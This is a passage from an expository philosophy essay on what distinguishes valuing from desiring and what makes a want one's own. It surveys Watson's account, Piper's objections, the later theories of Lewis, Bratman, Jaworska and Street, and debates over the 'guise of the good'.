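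Most people also value having appetites, and think that a life without hunger would lack something. This judgment goes beyond thinking that hungry people do well to enjoy their food, since someone could think that and still see nothing regrettable in a life without hunger. Watson says that this further judgment explains a eunuch's sense of loss, and the discomfort many people feel when they imagine a world in which tasteless capsules provide all nourishment and nobody is ever hungry. A being with no appetite for food could not fully understand what people see in dining, much as someone who has never craved tobacco is baffled that anyone would end a fine meal by inhaling smoke. Acting on appetite may be the most worthwhile part of a person's life. Still, having an appetite is not the same as valuing its object, as shown by the man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil.

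A desire can also change what a person says is good, but only for as long as it lasts. Watson describes such a desire as "coloring" the person's evaluations. Thinking it worthwhile to eat when hungry is different, because people think so even when they are full. Suppose that on Wednesday evening the cellist wants to send the message and also declares that her rival deserves it. She did not think so on Tuesday, and by Thursday she is ashamed of having said it. If someone had questioned her while she was typing, she would have given the message a high score in the worth column, and her two systems would have seemed to match.

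Watson notes that the cause is sometimes the conditions in which the desire arises, such as drinking, rather than the desire itself. He suspects that such judgments are often in some sense self-deceptive, and he admits that they make it harder to say what a person's values are. His reference to a cool moment deals with the cellist's case, since her calm judgments before and after agree. But calm people are not always right about themselves. An employee might see that her boss exploits her only when she is angry, and spend the rest of the week telling herself that everything is fine. Watson could say, probably rightly, that her calm judgments are self-deceptive, but his definition gives no way to decide which of her judgments are self-deceptive.

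Upbringing can also leave a person with attitudes she does not endorse. A woman may feel guilty at the thought of moving away from her family although she does not judge that she ought to stay. A man whose parents taught him that divorce is always wrong may recoil from it, and even call it wicked, when he sees no justification for continuing his marriage. Watson calls such attitudes acculturated and classes them with the appetites because they too persist independently of what the person judges. In Freud's terms, a person can be as estranged from the superego (internalized prohibitions) as from the id (basic drives). So feeling guilty or using moral language does not prove that someone holds a value. A person with a puritan upbringing may judge that sexual pleasure is worth pursuing and still feel guilty about it.

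Watson's examples are attitudes that rest *only* on upbringing, with no present judgment behind them. He cannot mean that an attitude fails to be a value just because it came from someone's parents, since most values did. This partly answers the problem of the surgeon. If the surgeon implants an aversion that the patient sees no reason to have, the patient has acquired a new desire but no new value. But the surgeon could also change the patient's judgments and the principles the patient would defend in a cool moment, and by the 1975 definition those would be the patient's values.

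Many philosophers want to resist that result. Zhang, in *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand and connoisseur*, reports a common argument that values are not a person's own if the person acquired them in a way that prevents him from developing or using the ability to evaluate them and how he got them. Watson could accept this, but he would have to add it to his theory, which defines a person's values by the judgments that person now makes and would defend.

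### Why nobody can disown all of his values

Watson says a person's valuational system makes up his standpoint, the point of view from which he judges the world. He argues that nobody can coherently dissociate himself from the whole system. To dissociate oneself from an end or principle is to repudiate it, and unless a person is deceiving himself, what he repudiates is no longer one of his values. But he needs some other value to repudiate it. A monk might give up his vow of obedience because he has come to think it makes him dishonest, and he would then be relying on the value he places on honesty. If he gave up every value at once, he would have no point of view from which to object to anything, and Watson says he would forfeit his identity as an agent.

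This is why Watson thinks values escape the objection he made to Frankfurt. The unwilling addict can reject his craving completely and still have it. He could also reject a second-order volition and still have it, since it is only another desire. A value seems different, because a person who truly rejects it no longer has it.

The argument does not imply that a person must keep any particular value, or that everyone has a single, complete standpoint. Watson allows for conflicts that nobody can resolve and for questions on which a person doesn't know what to think. In extreme cases a person may be so divided that he has more than one standpoint, and Watson is inclined to say that this amounts to having none.

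At the end of the essay Watson places human beings between God and the animals. God, as traditionally conceived, is moved only by his own judgment of what is good, so his valuational and motivational systems cannot diverge. Animals are moved only by appetite and perhaps passion, and they have no valuational system, so the two cannot diverge in them either. On this view, a dog that wants the meat on the table but is afraid of being hit has a conflict between two desires. Frankfurt also thinks that animals lack something needed for free will, but he identifies it as second-order volitions, while Watson identifies it as judgments of worth.

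Watson gives no evidence for this claim and qualifies it with the words "or so we normally think." His definition does set a high standard. The dog may hesitate and even take account of how far away its owner is, but the relative strength of its hunger and fear could explain this without any judgment that one course is better. Human beings have both kinds of motivation, and Watson says they are "only more or less free agents, typically less."

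### Piper's charge of moral paralysis

The standpoint argument assumes that a person's values represent him and that his appetites do not. Piper (1985), in *Two Conceptions of the Self*, asks what entitles Watson to assume this. Piper had first argued that Frankfurt's theory leads to "moral paralysis." If a person can always question his desires from a higher level, he can never act on any of them wholeheartedly. Since people do act wholeheartedly, the theory must misdescribe them. Piper grants that Watson seems to avoid this problem by placing a person's values at the first level, but argues that it returns in two ways.

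One objection is that a person's values still need justification even if she says they define a defensible life, because calling a life defensible does not make it so. Piper imagines someone whose favorite activity is howling at the moon, and asks why that could not define the good, fulfilling and defensible life for her. Unless Watson can say why such values are rational, he has only moved the regress from desires to values.

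Watson can answer part of this. He is explaining what it is to value something, and people can value things that are not worth valuing. If the howler would calmly and honestly defend her way of life, then she values howling, though others may think her mistaken. That is a sensible result for a theory of valuing, but it does not explain why her judgment should have more authority over her than her appetites do, which is the subject of Piper's other argument.

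If a person has two independent sources of motivation, Piper argues, it must be an open question which of them she identifies with on a given occasion. When she acts, she is trying to bring about an outcome she has in mind, so whichever source causes the action expresses who she is at that moment. If the action goes against reason, "so much the worse" for reason. Piper then asks which source ought to prevail, and who or what could settle the matter. The person can reproach herself for weakness if she follows desire, and may be left frustrated and full of regret if she follows reason. If the two are equally strong, she will be stuck like Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally attractive bales of hay. Otherwise, the stronger one will push her into action without her having any say. Piper repeats the argument in a later book, *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, and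 concludes in its chapter on rational final ends that Watson's picture leaves the problem of paralysis "not resolved but exacerbated."

The prediction of literal paralysis is weak because it requires an exact tie. The cellist's motivations of 5 and 7 on Tuesday are unequal, so they produce action. Piper's more serious complaint is that the person seems to become a spectator to a conflict between two forces. But this fits poorly with the claim that whichever source causes an action expresses the self. If that claim were true, she would be present in whatever she did, and nothing would have pushed her from outside. The kleptomaniac's theft would also express him as fully as anything else he does, and Watson's theory was meant to explain why it seems not to.

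Watson also has a reply to the question of which part ought to prevail. That question is about what is best to do, and a person can answer it only by making a judgment of worth. Her appetites may determine what she does, but they include no judgment about what she should do. So if she asks the question, she is already relying on her valuational system. This defense seems to me stronger than Piper allows, though it shows only that values settle deliberation. A person might still feel that the conclusion she reaches does not reflect who she really is.

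Piper adds that Watson goes too far in playing down self-reflection. A person can have a reason to do something because the kind of person they hope to be would do it. But Watson says only that people need not *usually* start by asking about their own desires, and he has no reason to exclude such ideals from the valuational system.

### Judging a thing good without valuing it

People sometimes feel estranged from their own judgments of worth. Zhang describes a music lover who judges death metal to be good. She may have learned in a college course that it has distinctive musical value, and she has gone to several concerts, but she decides that it isn't for her and isn't worth the headaches. She still thinks death metal is good, but it would be odd to say she values it.

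The same thing can happen with larger matters. A lawyer might sincerely conclude that becoming a partner in her firm would be the best life open to her. She can defend that conclusion calmly and at length, yet it leaves her cold, as if she were advising a client. She still thinks it is true, so she has not repudiated it. She can feel as distant from her judgment as the addict feels from his craving and still go on making it, which begins to weaken the contrast between values and cravings.

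Watson's test of motivation does not remove the difficulty. If the lawyer feels no inclination to seek the partnership, Watson can say that she does not really value it. But then judging a thing good is not enough for valuing it, even though he wrote in 1975 that to think a thing good is at the same time to desire it. If she feels a faint inclination, she passes the test but is still estranged.

Watson conceded the point in *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), which Zhang lists among the papers that distinguish valuing something from judging it good. Zhang's main example shows that the obvious repair, defining valuing as judging a thing good and also wanting it, is too simple. That definition is roughly the "thin" sense of valuing that Zhang takes from Alfred Mele. In the example, Peta thinks that ice cream sandwiches are delicious and full of vitamins, but she is eating one only because her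 friends have bet that she will. Peter thinks the same about them and eats one every Sunday for those reasons. Both have the judgment and the desire, but only Peter's desire comes from the good qualities he sees in the sandwiches. So even after Watson's concession, the repaired definition needs his idea that the source of a want matters.

A further objection is that people can wholeheartedly do what they judge to be second best. Suppose a man thinks it would be better on the whole to spend Saturday at a family reunion, but the waves are good, so he goes surfing. He has a wonderful day, feels no regret, and never feels that an alien force is moving him. On the 1975 theory, his motivational system has departed from his valuational system, just as the kleptomaniac's does. Yet the surfing seems to be entirely his own doing. Watson recognized this problem too in the 1987 paper. Separating valuing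 from judging good does not solve it, because the man may value both the surfing and the reunion and still rank the reunion higher.

Killmister, in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, discusses a related case, in which people treat a desire or fear as a reason even though they think it unreasonable. Sally is afraid of flying, so she drives to her holiday even though she knows that planes are much safer than cars. She might be doing so only to spare herself the distress. But she might also regard the fear as an important part of who she is, and think that she would be untrue to herself if she ignored it. Killmister concludes that a person can endorse an attitude in two ways, either as reasonable or as a reason for acting.

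Sally differs from the surfer because she does what she thinks she has most reason to do. Killmister is criticizing Frankfurt and later writers, but her distinction also complicates Watson's account. Sally bases her judgment about what she should do partly on a fear that she criticizes, so her valuational system contains something she does not think well of.

The basic distinction between desiring and valuing survives these cases, since the squash player still wants to injure his opponent and sees nothing good in doing so. But the cases cast doubt on whether that distinction can explain which actions are a person's own. The kleptomaniac and the surfer both act against their judgment of what is best, but only the kleptomaniac seems to be acting against himself. To explain that difference, Watson needs some notion of identification that goes beyond a ranking of what is worth doing.

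## Later accounts of what makes a want one's own

Frankfurt's theory distinguishes the surfer from the kleptomaniac, because the surfer is glad that he loves surfing, while the kleptomaniac would happily be rid of his urge to steal. But it has trouble explaining why a want about a want should have any authority. Watson's theory has less trouble with authority, but it puts the two men in the same class.

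Later philosophers have tried to fix these weaknesses. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord and Smith (2014) point out in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own* that some writers ask what makes a desire a person's own in order to explain freedom, and others in order to explain valuing. Frankfurt wanted to explain freedom, and later argued that the idea of a desire of one's own does not help explain valuing. David Lewis and Sharon Street are mainly interested in valuing, Michael Bratman starts from identification, and Agnieszka Jaworska has written about both.

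### Lewis: wanting to want

David Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (1999; first published 1989) uses Frankfurt's second-order desires to answer Watson's question about values. On this account, to value something is to desire to desire it. The unwilling addict desires the drug but does not desire to desire it, so he does not value it. If he wishes quiet evenings at home appealed to him, he values them, even in a week when he cannot stand them.

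Lewis could not easily have adopted Watson's view that valuing is a kind of judgment, because he wanted to define value in terms of valuing. Roughly, something is a value if people would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. If valuing a thing meant judging that it is a value, this definition would be circular. Lewis also sided with Hume. Daniel Nolan explains in *What Would Lewis Do?* (2021) that Lewis traced human action to beliefs and desires, and thought that theories treating desires as beliefs about what is good face fatal objections. Second-order desires let him separate valuing from desiring without giving reason a motivating power of its own.

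The ideal conditions are those of full imaginative acquaintance, which roughly means imagining vividly and accurately what having the thing would be like. Suppose a woman who has always lived in a crowded house values solitude, in that she wishes she wanted it more than she does. She has never pictured a month alone. If she imagined the silence and boredom as well as the freedom, she might stop wishing that she wanted it. In that case solitude is not a value for her, even though she values it now. So people can be wrong about what is valuable, even though value depends on their attitudes. Value also depends on whose attitudes count. Lewis defined it by what "we" would be disposed to value, and Nolan notes that if other people's dispositions differ enough, a speaker may be speaking only for himself.

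Watson held that anyone who values a thing must have some inclination to pursue it. Lewis's account ties valuing to motivation more loosely. As Nolan explains, people who do not desire what they value at least want to desire it, and they will be motivated to pursue it once they do desire it. This helps explain the case of the deeply depressed man who feels no pull toward his friends. If he wishes he wanted to see them, he still values their company and has lost only the desire for it.

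One good reason to treat valuing as a second-order desire, rather than a higher one, is that people sometimes want to value things they do not value. A man who cares only for success might see his friends enjoying their gardens and wish that he valued leisure. He does not want to want leisure, but he would like to be someone who did, which is a third-order desire. If valuing were a third-order desire, or a person's highest-order desire, his wish to value leisure would mean that he already valued it.

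A judgment that something is good can be more or less certain, and the good can be more or less important. Smith argues that the motivation it is rational to have varies with both, whereas a desire at any one time has only its strength. If valuing is desiring to desire, it involves two strengths. How strongly someone wants to have the desire might correspond to certainty, and how strong a desire he wants to have might correspond to importance. The match seems imperfect, though. A man may be quite certain that tidy bookshelves are a small good. On this proposal he strongly wants to have a weak desire for tidy shelves, but he probably doesn't much care whether he has that desire.

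Frankfurt's physician is a more direct counterexample. He wants to want the drug so that he can understand his patients, but he sees nothing good in taking it. The simple formula implies that he values the drug. An obvious repair is to count only the desires that a person wants to have for their own sake, which excludes the physician's craving because he wants it as a means. Even this may count too much as valuing. Someone who admires reckless people might value a longing for danger, and want to have it for its own sake, while seeing nothing good in danger itself.

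Michael Smith (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, a contribution to the same symposium as Lewis's paper, questions whether higher-order attitudes can explain why a person would consider giving up some attitudes but not others. Smith dislikes constant grinning, but would readily consider getting rid of this distaste if someone offered him a method and a motive. His concern for justice seems different, because he cannot seriously consider getting rid of it. Some philosophers had explained the difference by saying that a just person also dislikes the thought of himself without that concern. Smith replies that this leaves the concern as arbitrary as before, because a version of him who cared only for himself could equally dislike the thought of caring about justice. He thinks people object to losing their concern for justice because they believe it is justified.

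If Smith is right, at least some desires to desire rest on judgments of worth, as Watson said. Lewis can reply that he is defining an attitude and does not have to justify it. He also denied that it would help to call the disposition to value the right things a part of "rationality". His reply protects the definition from the charge of arbitrariness, but it leaves unexplained why what a person values should have more authority over him than what he craves.

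### Bratman: policies for treating desires as reasons

Michael Bratman, known for his work on intention and planning, offers an explanation of that authority. In *Identification, Decision, and Treating as a Reason* (1996), he proposed that a person identifies with a desire by deciding to treat it as a reason and then doing so in reasoning, planning and action. His later work gives the central role to policies, which are general intentions about how to treat a desire whenever it comes up.

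Suppose a woman shares custody of her son with her former husband, and she often wants to make his life difficult. She adopts a policy of giving this desire no weight when they arrange the holidays. The desire may stay strong, and she may occasionally act on it, but she does not plan around it or count its satisfaction as a reason for any arrangement. She has the opposite policy toward her desire to see her son on his birthday. She books time off months ahead, turns down other invitations, and expects to do the same next year.

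According to Bratman, the birthday desire is her own and the spiteful one is not, because of what her policies do. In a passage that Sayre-McCord and Smith quote, he says that such policies "play central roles in the cross-temporal organization of our temporally extended lives." They connect what she decided last year with what she does now and later, which helps make hers a single life rather than a series of episodes. This answers Watson's complaint that a second-order volition is just one more desire in the conflict. A sudden wish to be ruled by one's recklessness is also a higher-order attitude, but it does not organize one's life over time. A policy gets its authority from organizing a life in this way, not from its place in a hierarchy, so it needs no third-order attitude to support it.

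Policies can also determine which wants are a person's own when judgments of worth leave the matter open. A young man might judge that a life in music and a life in medicine would be equally good. Once he chooses medicine, he gives a lot of weight to his desire to understand the kidney and little to his desire to practice scales, although he thinks no less of music. Watson's account ranks the two lives equally, so it cannot explain why one of these desires now counts as his own and the other does not. Policies can also account for the surfer, if he has a settled policy of giving good waves great weight, even on days when he thinks something else would be better.

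Sayre-McCord and Smith consider Bratman's account the most plausible version of the hierarchical view, but they pose a dilemma for it by asking whether someone could have a policy of treating a desire as a reason while believing that it provides none. If she could, it is hard to see why the policy would make the desire her own. If she could not, that is probably because having the policy amounts to thinking that the desire provides a reason, and then Bratman is relying on the kind of evaluative judgment he was trying to do without.

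The dilemma is strongest when policy and belief conflict. Out of long habit, a clerk might always give weight to his desire to impress his manager while thinking that impressing the manager is pointless. His policy organizes years of his working life, yet he still seems estranged from it. The medical student, by contrast, believes that both of his desires give him reasons, and his policy settles how much weight each will get. Bratman can therefore grant that some judgment of worth has to be in place and still say that policies settle questions that the judgment leaves open. His account would then add to Watson's more than compete with it.

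Sayre-McCord and Smith also object to hierarchical theories because people identify with beliefs as well as desires. Wanting to have a belief, and wanting it to guide one's actions, seems to them more like wishful thinking than identification. Bratman's account does better, because a person can have a policy of treating what she believes as a reason. Sayre-McCord and Smith's own proposal relies on stability. They imagine a mother who is equally confident that the Sydney Swans are the strongest team in Australian Rules football and that her son is a responsible supermarket employee. A few results could change her mind about the team, but almost nothing could change it about her son. The belief about her son is characteristic of her, even if she holds it because of wishful thinking.

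Sayre-McCord and Smith apply the same test to desires. An alcoholic may sincerely want not to be moved by her desire to drink, yet the desire may be so central to who she is that she could not honestly disown it. They do not conclude that she drinks autonomously. They want to separate the question of which attitudes a person really has from the question of which attitudes would make her free. This distinction weakens the charge that Frankfurt encourages self-deception, because the unwilling addict can admit that the craving is a fact about him, even a large one, without endorsing it.

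### Jaworska: caring without reflection

Frankfurt, Lewis and Bratman all require a person to have attitudes toward his own desires. Watson requires him to rank what is worth doing and to have principles he would defend in a cool moment. These conditions exclude people who cannot reflect in such ways, and Agnieszka Jaworska argues that some of those people do value things.

Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, responds to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who argued that doctors and families should follow the wishes that people with dementia expressed before they became ill. Dworkin argued that this serves the patient's well-being and that respect for the patient's autonomy requires it. The well-being argument depends on what he called critical interests, which are interests in having what one judges to make a life good, as opposed to interests in pleasant experiences.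 Dworkin thought patients with dementia can no longer form critical interests because they have lost their sense of their lives as a whole. If he is right, the only values to consult are those the patient held before the illness.

Jaworska argues that a person can value something without grasping her life as a whole, because she can show the signs of valuing in the present. She thinks she would lose something if she stopped caring about the thing, and her sense of her own worth depends partly on living up to it. Alzheimer's disease usually damages memory early, so a patient may lose track of her past while these attitudes survive. A retired nurse, for example, might be unable to say what year it is or whether her husband is alive, yet spend every afternoon going around the day room helping weaker patients with their cups. She is proud when she manages it, ashamed when she spills, and offended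 if the staff suggest that she sit down and enjoy the music. She thinks that helping matters beyond keeping her occupied, and she would think less of herself if she stopped.

Such patients often cannot work out what their values require. In one of Jaworska's cases, a person with dementia badly wants a new truck and fails to see that buying it would threaten the financial security of grandchildren whose welfare the person values. The patient still has the value but can no longer connect it to the purchase, and another person can help them do so. The example also shows that Jaworska does not treat everything a patient wants as a value. Jaworska's view implies that patients' present attitudes count for something in their own right in medical care. *Remaining True to Ourselves* describes a view of this kind, on which the capacity to value, care or find meaning in things gives a person's present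 perspective a certain standing.

Jaworska's later paper *Caring and Internality* extends the argument from valuing to caring, which she thinks demands even less. On her account, to care about someone is to have a set of emotions that are connected because they all respond to how that person is doing. A small girl who cares about her brother is frightened when he climbs too high, relieved when he gets down, happy when he wins a game, and sad when he is ill. Her relief makes sense only because of the earlier fear. The emotions therefore connect different times in her life, much as Bratman's policies do, although she has no policies and has never thought about her own desires. Jaworska concludes that the girl's desire to help her brother is her own in a way that a passing itch or craving is not. Packard's *Marginal Agents* connects Jaworska's work with people whose agency others may doubt,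 including young children.

This view of caring differs from Frankfurt's, which kept a second-order attitude at its center. It also accounts easily for the surfer. He watches the forecasts, is disheartened by a flat week and remembers particular waves for years, so on this view he cares about surfing however he ranks it.

An addict's emotions can be coherent too. He is anxious when his supply runs low, relieved when the dealer answers, and miserable when the dealer does not. If coherent emotions are enough for caring, even the unwilling addict seems to care about the drug, and the craving is his own. Jaworska's best reply is probably that his emotions depend on his access to the drug and not on how anything else is faring, while the girl's fear is for her brother. That distinction works well for people and animals, but it is harder to apply to surfing, since a wave cannot do well or badly,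 and most of the surfer's emotions also concern whether he will get what he wants.

A person can also care about something without valuing it. A woman may still care about a man who has treated her badly, worry when he drives home drunk, and think that he deserves none of her concern. That concern is plausibly her own, as Jaworska's account implies, and calling it an alien force would be a kind of self-deception. But she does not think it is worth having. Caring therefore explains what makes a desire part of someone better than it explains what it is to value the desire's object.

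### Street: valuing and its commitments

Sharon Street needs a sharp line between valuing and desiring because her theory makes value depend entirely on valuing. On this view, which philosophers call constructivism, a thing's value is "entailed from within the point of view" of a creature that already values things (Street, quoted in Walden 2018, *Practical Reason Not as Such*). If mere cravings were part of that point of view, the drug would be valuable for the unwilling addict simply because he craves it.

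In papers from 2008 and 2012, Street distinguishes valuing from mere desire by its range of emotions, its structure and its commitment to taking the means to what is valued. A man who merely wants an ice cream will usually feel only disappointment if the shop is closed. A man who values honesty may feel guilt at his own lie, indignation at someone else's, and admiration for a witness who tells the truth to her own disadvantage. His valuing is also more complex than simple attraction, since it is connected to how he sees himself and to his views about promises, friends and work. On this account, the lawyer who is unmoved by the thought of a partnership does not value it, even though she judges it best, because she lacks almost everything that normally goes with valuing.

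Valuing, by its nature, also commits a person to means. Someone can want to speak Italian and have no desire to study verbs. But if he takes himself to have a reason to learn Italian, and fully realizes that he cannot do it without studying the verbs, then in Street's view he cannot also think that he has no reason at all to study them. If he said so and understood what he was saying, we should conclude that he does not really take himself to have a reason to learn the language. He can still be too lazy to study them, because the claim is about what he counts as a reason and not about what he does.

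Street uses the same idea of a standpoint to say when a judgment about reasons is correct. Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* quotes Street's 2008 definition, on which a person has a reason to do something if the judgment that she has it "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint" of her other judgments about reasons. This resembles Watson's point that people can reject one value only by relying on others. The definition also improves on his appeal to cool moments, which could not settle whether the exploited employee is right when she is angry or when she is calm. Her other judgments, about how employers should treat people and what she would tell a friend in her place, support the judgment she makes when angry. For Street, the employee's mood when making a judgment does not matter in itself.

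The commitment to means creates a difficulty. In *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, Adam Greif (2025) notes that constructivism is supposed to allow for mistakes about what one has reason to do without relying on substantive assumptions about what is good, and he disputes that it has such strengths. The more strictly valuing excludes incoherence, the harder it is to see how a person could value something and get its implications wrong. Street's condition that the person be fully aware of what he is thinking leaves some room for such mistakes, since people often fail to connect two thoughts. The person with dementia who wants a truck can still value the grandchildren's security, because that person does not see how the two are connected. It is less clear that nobody could see the connection and still resist it.

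It can also be unclear what a person's values commit her to. Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, consider Street's explanation of what "follows" from a practical point of view informal and try to replace it with an exact account of the meaning of "ought". Even an exact account would not remove the problem of implanted values, since each judgment in an implanted set could withstand scrutiny in light of the others.

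### Three cases

The unwilling addict suffers from what Scanlon calls an internal unfreedom, which is bad from his own point of view. The six accounts largely agree that his craving is not his own. They disagree much more about a three-year-old who sees her father crying and wants to comfort him. She probably cannot reflect on her desires, so the accounts that require reflection imply that this desire is no more her own than her desire for a biscuit. I think this is a serious problem for them as accounts of what makes a desire one's own, but less serious for them as accounts of responsibility, since few people would hold so young a child responsible.

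The remaining case is the man who recoils from divorce only because of his upbringing. Whether his aversion is his own depends on different further facts about him under each account, so anyone who uses the accounts as tests, including tests of an artificial system, will need different evidence for each. The table applies each account to the three cases.

| Account | Unwilling addict | Child comforting her father | Man who recoils from divorce |
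|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | The craving moves him against his will, because he wants a different desire to win. | She is a wanton, so no desire is more her own than another. | The aversion is his if he wants it to move him and is satisfied with that. Its origin does not matter. |
| Watson | He desires the drug but does not judge it worth taking. | She probably has no values yet, since she cannot rank or defend ends. | It is not one of his values, because no present judgment supports it. |
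| Lewis | He does not value the drug, because he does not want to want it. | She values nothing until she can have desires about her desires. | He values staying married only if he wants to want it. |
| Bratman | The craving is not his if his policy is to give it no weight. | She has no policies about her desires, so she does not identify with any. | The aversion is his if he has a settled policy of treating it as a reason. |
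| Jaworska | The craving alone is not caring, though his emotions about the drug make this hard to settle. | She cares about her father, so the desire is her own. | An isolated shudder is not his own. It may be if it belongs to a wider concern for his family. |
| Street | Craving the drug does not commit him to seeing any reason to get it. | She values his comfort only if she takes herself to have reasons, which is doubtful at three. | He does not value staying married if he sees no reason to stay. |

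## Two denials: that desire can lack value, and that endorsement has authority

All six accounts assume that a person can want something while seeing no good in it, and most also hold that some form of endorsement makes a desire more fully a person's own. An old tradition rejects the first assumption, holding that anyone who wants a thing sees some good in it. If this is right, Watson misdescribed his examples. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, who later developed a theory of desire based on reward learning, challenge the second assumption. They hold that an action can express who a person is even if it doesn't come from what he endorses.

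### Radio Man

Philosophers call the traditional view the guise of the good. Margot Must, describing Francesco Orsi's 2023 history of the idea, reports that most philosophers of the past accepted it. Thomas Hobbes instead thought that people simply call good whatever they want. Lauria and Deonna write in *The Nature of Desire* (2017) that most philosophers since Hume have assumed that desires are essentially states that motivate.

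A classic argument against this motivational view uses Warren Quinn's Radio Man, who has a bare disposition to turn on radios. This disposition combines with his beliefs to produce action, as desires do, so his behavior is more than a reflex. Smithies and Weiss add, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, that he will enter a room if he believes there are radios in it, but not if he believes they are wired with explosives.

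Quinn claims that this state gives the man no reason to turn on a radio, even when doing so would have no downside. It may help explain what caused him to do it, but it "does not make the act sensible." Hunger, by contrast, usually makes sense of a trip to the kitchen, including to the hungry person. If desires make actions reasonable from the agent's point of view, and a bare disposition cannot do this, then a desire must be more than a disposition. Quinn thinks a bare disposition lacks the thought that the action leads to something good or away from something bad.

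G. E. M. Anscombe argued that one can keep asking why a person wants a thing until the answer mentions something desirable about it. Tenenbaum, in *The Guise of the Good*, illustrates this with a man pumping water. If he says he wants the water to flow a mile further south, it is natural to ask why, and the question is settled once he explains that it will reach children who have no clean water.

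Radio Man alone does not refute Watson, who could accept the case as an extreme example of a desire that gives no reason to act. It is also not obvious that the missing element is a thought about what is good. Smithies and Weiss agree with Quinn that the man has no reason to turn on radios, and they add that he has no desire to, but they think he lacks a feeling of attraction. They distinguish attraction from compulsion, since someone can have an irresistible urge to vomit without feeling at all attracted to it. They think attraction gives a person some reason to act even without a belief that the action is worthwhile, so a man with a yen to drink a can of paint has a reason to drink it, though the certainty of getting sick far outweighs that reason.

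Watson's squash player is quite unlike Radio Man, because hitting his opponent briefly appeals to him. The guise of the good offers an explanation of that appeal.

### Desires as appearances of value

Tenenbaum suggests that the squash player is like someone who views the Müller-Lyer illusion after measuring its lines. The two lines are the same length, but they still look unequal to him because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. Similarly, smashing his opponent in the face still appears good to the squash player even though he knows there is no value in it. On this view, desire relates to intentional action roughly as perceptual appearance relates to belief, and an unendorsed want is an appearance that the agent rejects.

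In an earlier book, *Appearances of the Good* (2007), Tenenbaum had identified desiring a thing with its appearing good. Graham Oddie makes the stronger claim that desires are experiences of value. If so, people might learn what is good from their desires much as they learn the shapes of things from sight, and the squash player's desire would be a misperception.

Hawkins (2008), in *Desiring the Bad under the Guise of the Good*, uses Watson's mother to explain why the desire should be understood as an appearance of good rather than a belief. If the mother believed that drowning her child would be good and also believed that it would be bad, she would be contradicting herself, but Watson describes a woman facing a temptation. Nor can the desire be explained by a belief that only the relief would be good, because she would then want relief from the crying, whereas Watson's mother wants, for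 a moment, to drown the child.

In an earlier essay with the same title as Tenenbaum's, *The Guise of the Good*, Velleman (1992) objects that a toddler wants all sorts of things before she has any concept of goodness. Adults presumably teach her the concept by training desires she already has. So how could candy appear *good* to her? Tenenbaum can answer that goodness need not be part of what she thinks. To believe that it is raining is to take it to be true that it is raining, and a child can do that without the concept of truth. Similarly, to want candy may just be to take it as good.

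Hawkins answers that toddlers have a simpler version of the concept. She cites experiments in which infants look surprised when one solid object seems to pass through another, which suggests that they are sensitive to how objects behave before they have a full concept of an object. She proposes that young children likewise come to feel that certain responses to a thing, such as reaching for it, fit it or make sense. The experiments did not test for any sense of value, and Hawkins presents that part of her account as a hypothesis.

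The comparison with illusions explains how the squash player can want to strike a blow he thinks worthless. It is less helpful if he actually strikes it, because people who know about the Müller-Lyer illusion do not usually act as if the lines were unequal. Tenenbaum says that a person who gives in to such a desire moves from a discredited appearance to treating the act as good, much as someone might irrationally form a belief on discredited evidence. Since treating the act as good is not a belief, he can still believe that the act is bad. This is harder to accept in the case of a kleptomaniac who despises his stealing even as he does it. Some defenders of the guise of the good, including Joseph Raz, allow exceptions, typically when a person lacks full control of what he does.

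### Desires as beliefs about reasons

Alex Gregory, in *The Guise of Reasons*, prefers to say that people desire to do only what they believe they have reason to do. In later work he goes further and identifies the desire with the belief. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, explains that Gregory counts a belief about reasons as a desire only if it has the right connection to motivation. On Gregory's view, Radio Man's behavior is unintelligible because he does not believe he has any reason to turn on radios.

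Gregory's main argument against the appearance view is that people can reason themselves out of desires but not out of illusions. Suppose a woman wants a cup of coffee, remembers that it would be her third before noon, and realizes it would make her feel sick. Her desire disappears, as a belief would given contrary evidence. By contrast, the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion look unequal no matter what she learns about them.

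McCormack, who defends the appearance view, replies that desires respond to evidence indirectly, because how good a thing appears depends on how the person already represents it. When the woman thinks of the coffee as something that will make her sick, it no longer appeals to her. Other desires are less sensitive to what a person knows. McCormack argues that the appearance view can explain both kinds, while Gregory's view implies that desires are more responsive to evidence than they are.

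Watson's examples support McCormack here. The squash player is not missing any evidence about the blow, and thinking it over might not rid him of the urge. Gregory's view implies that the squash player believes he has some reason to strike. In the cellist's table, the cruel message would have an entry in the worth column after all, perhaps a very low one. Watson contrasts the celibate, who thinks he is giving up something of value, with the man who blames the devil for his inclinations. On Gregory's view, either the two men differ only in degree or the second contradicts himself. People do hold contradictory beliefs, but Gregory's view attributes a mistake in reasoning to everyone who has an urge he thinks worthless, and most such people seem to have made no mistake unless they act on it.

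### Wanting the bad

In *Desiring the Bad* (1979), Michael Stocker complained that philosophers overwhelmingly believed that "the good and only the good attracts" (quoted in Tenenbaum). The paper helped revive opposition to this view, known as the guise of the good. Critics point to perversity, in which the badness of an act attracts someone to it, and to depression and accidie, a listless state in which a person still recognizes what is good but does not care to pursue it.

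A depressed woman who knows that a walk would do her good but has no desire to take one shows that seeing the good in something is not enough for wanting it. This does not refute the guise of the good, which holds only that seeing the good is necessary. Perversity challenges that claim more directly, and the usual example is Satan, who says "Evil, be thou my good." Anscombe replied that even Satan sees a good in evil, the freedom of refusing to submit. Tenenbaum adds that Satan shows no interest in foul-tasting food or badly played music, as he presumably would if badness as such attracted him. *Is Satan a lover of the good?* (2000) argues that such replies make perverse agents out to be secret lovers of the good, when they love only success in action.

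Velleman objects to the whole picture of the agent as someone who pursues value. He calls such an agent "a square" and wants a theory with room for people who are disaffected, silly or satanic. Hawkins illustrates silliness with Frances, a young badger in a children's book who eats her lunch so that the sandwich, the pickle and the milk all run out together. Frances enjoys this, but it would be strange to say she believes in its worth. Hawkins still finds it natural to say she sees something good in it.

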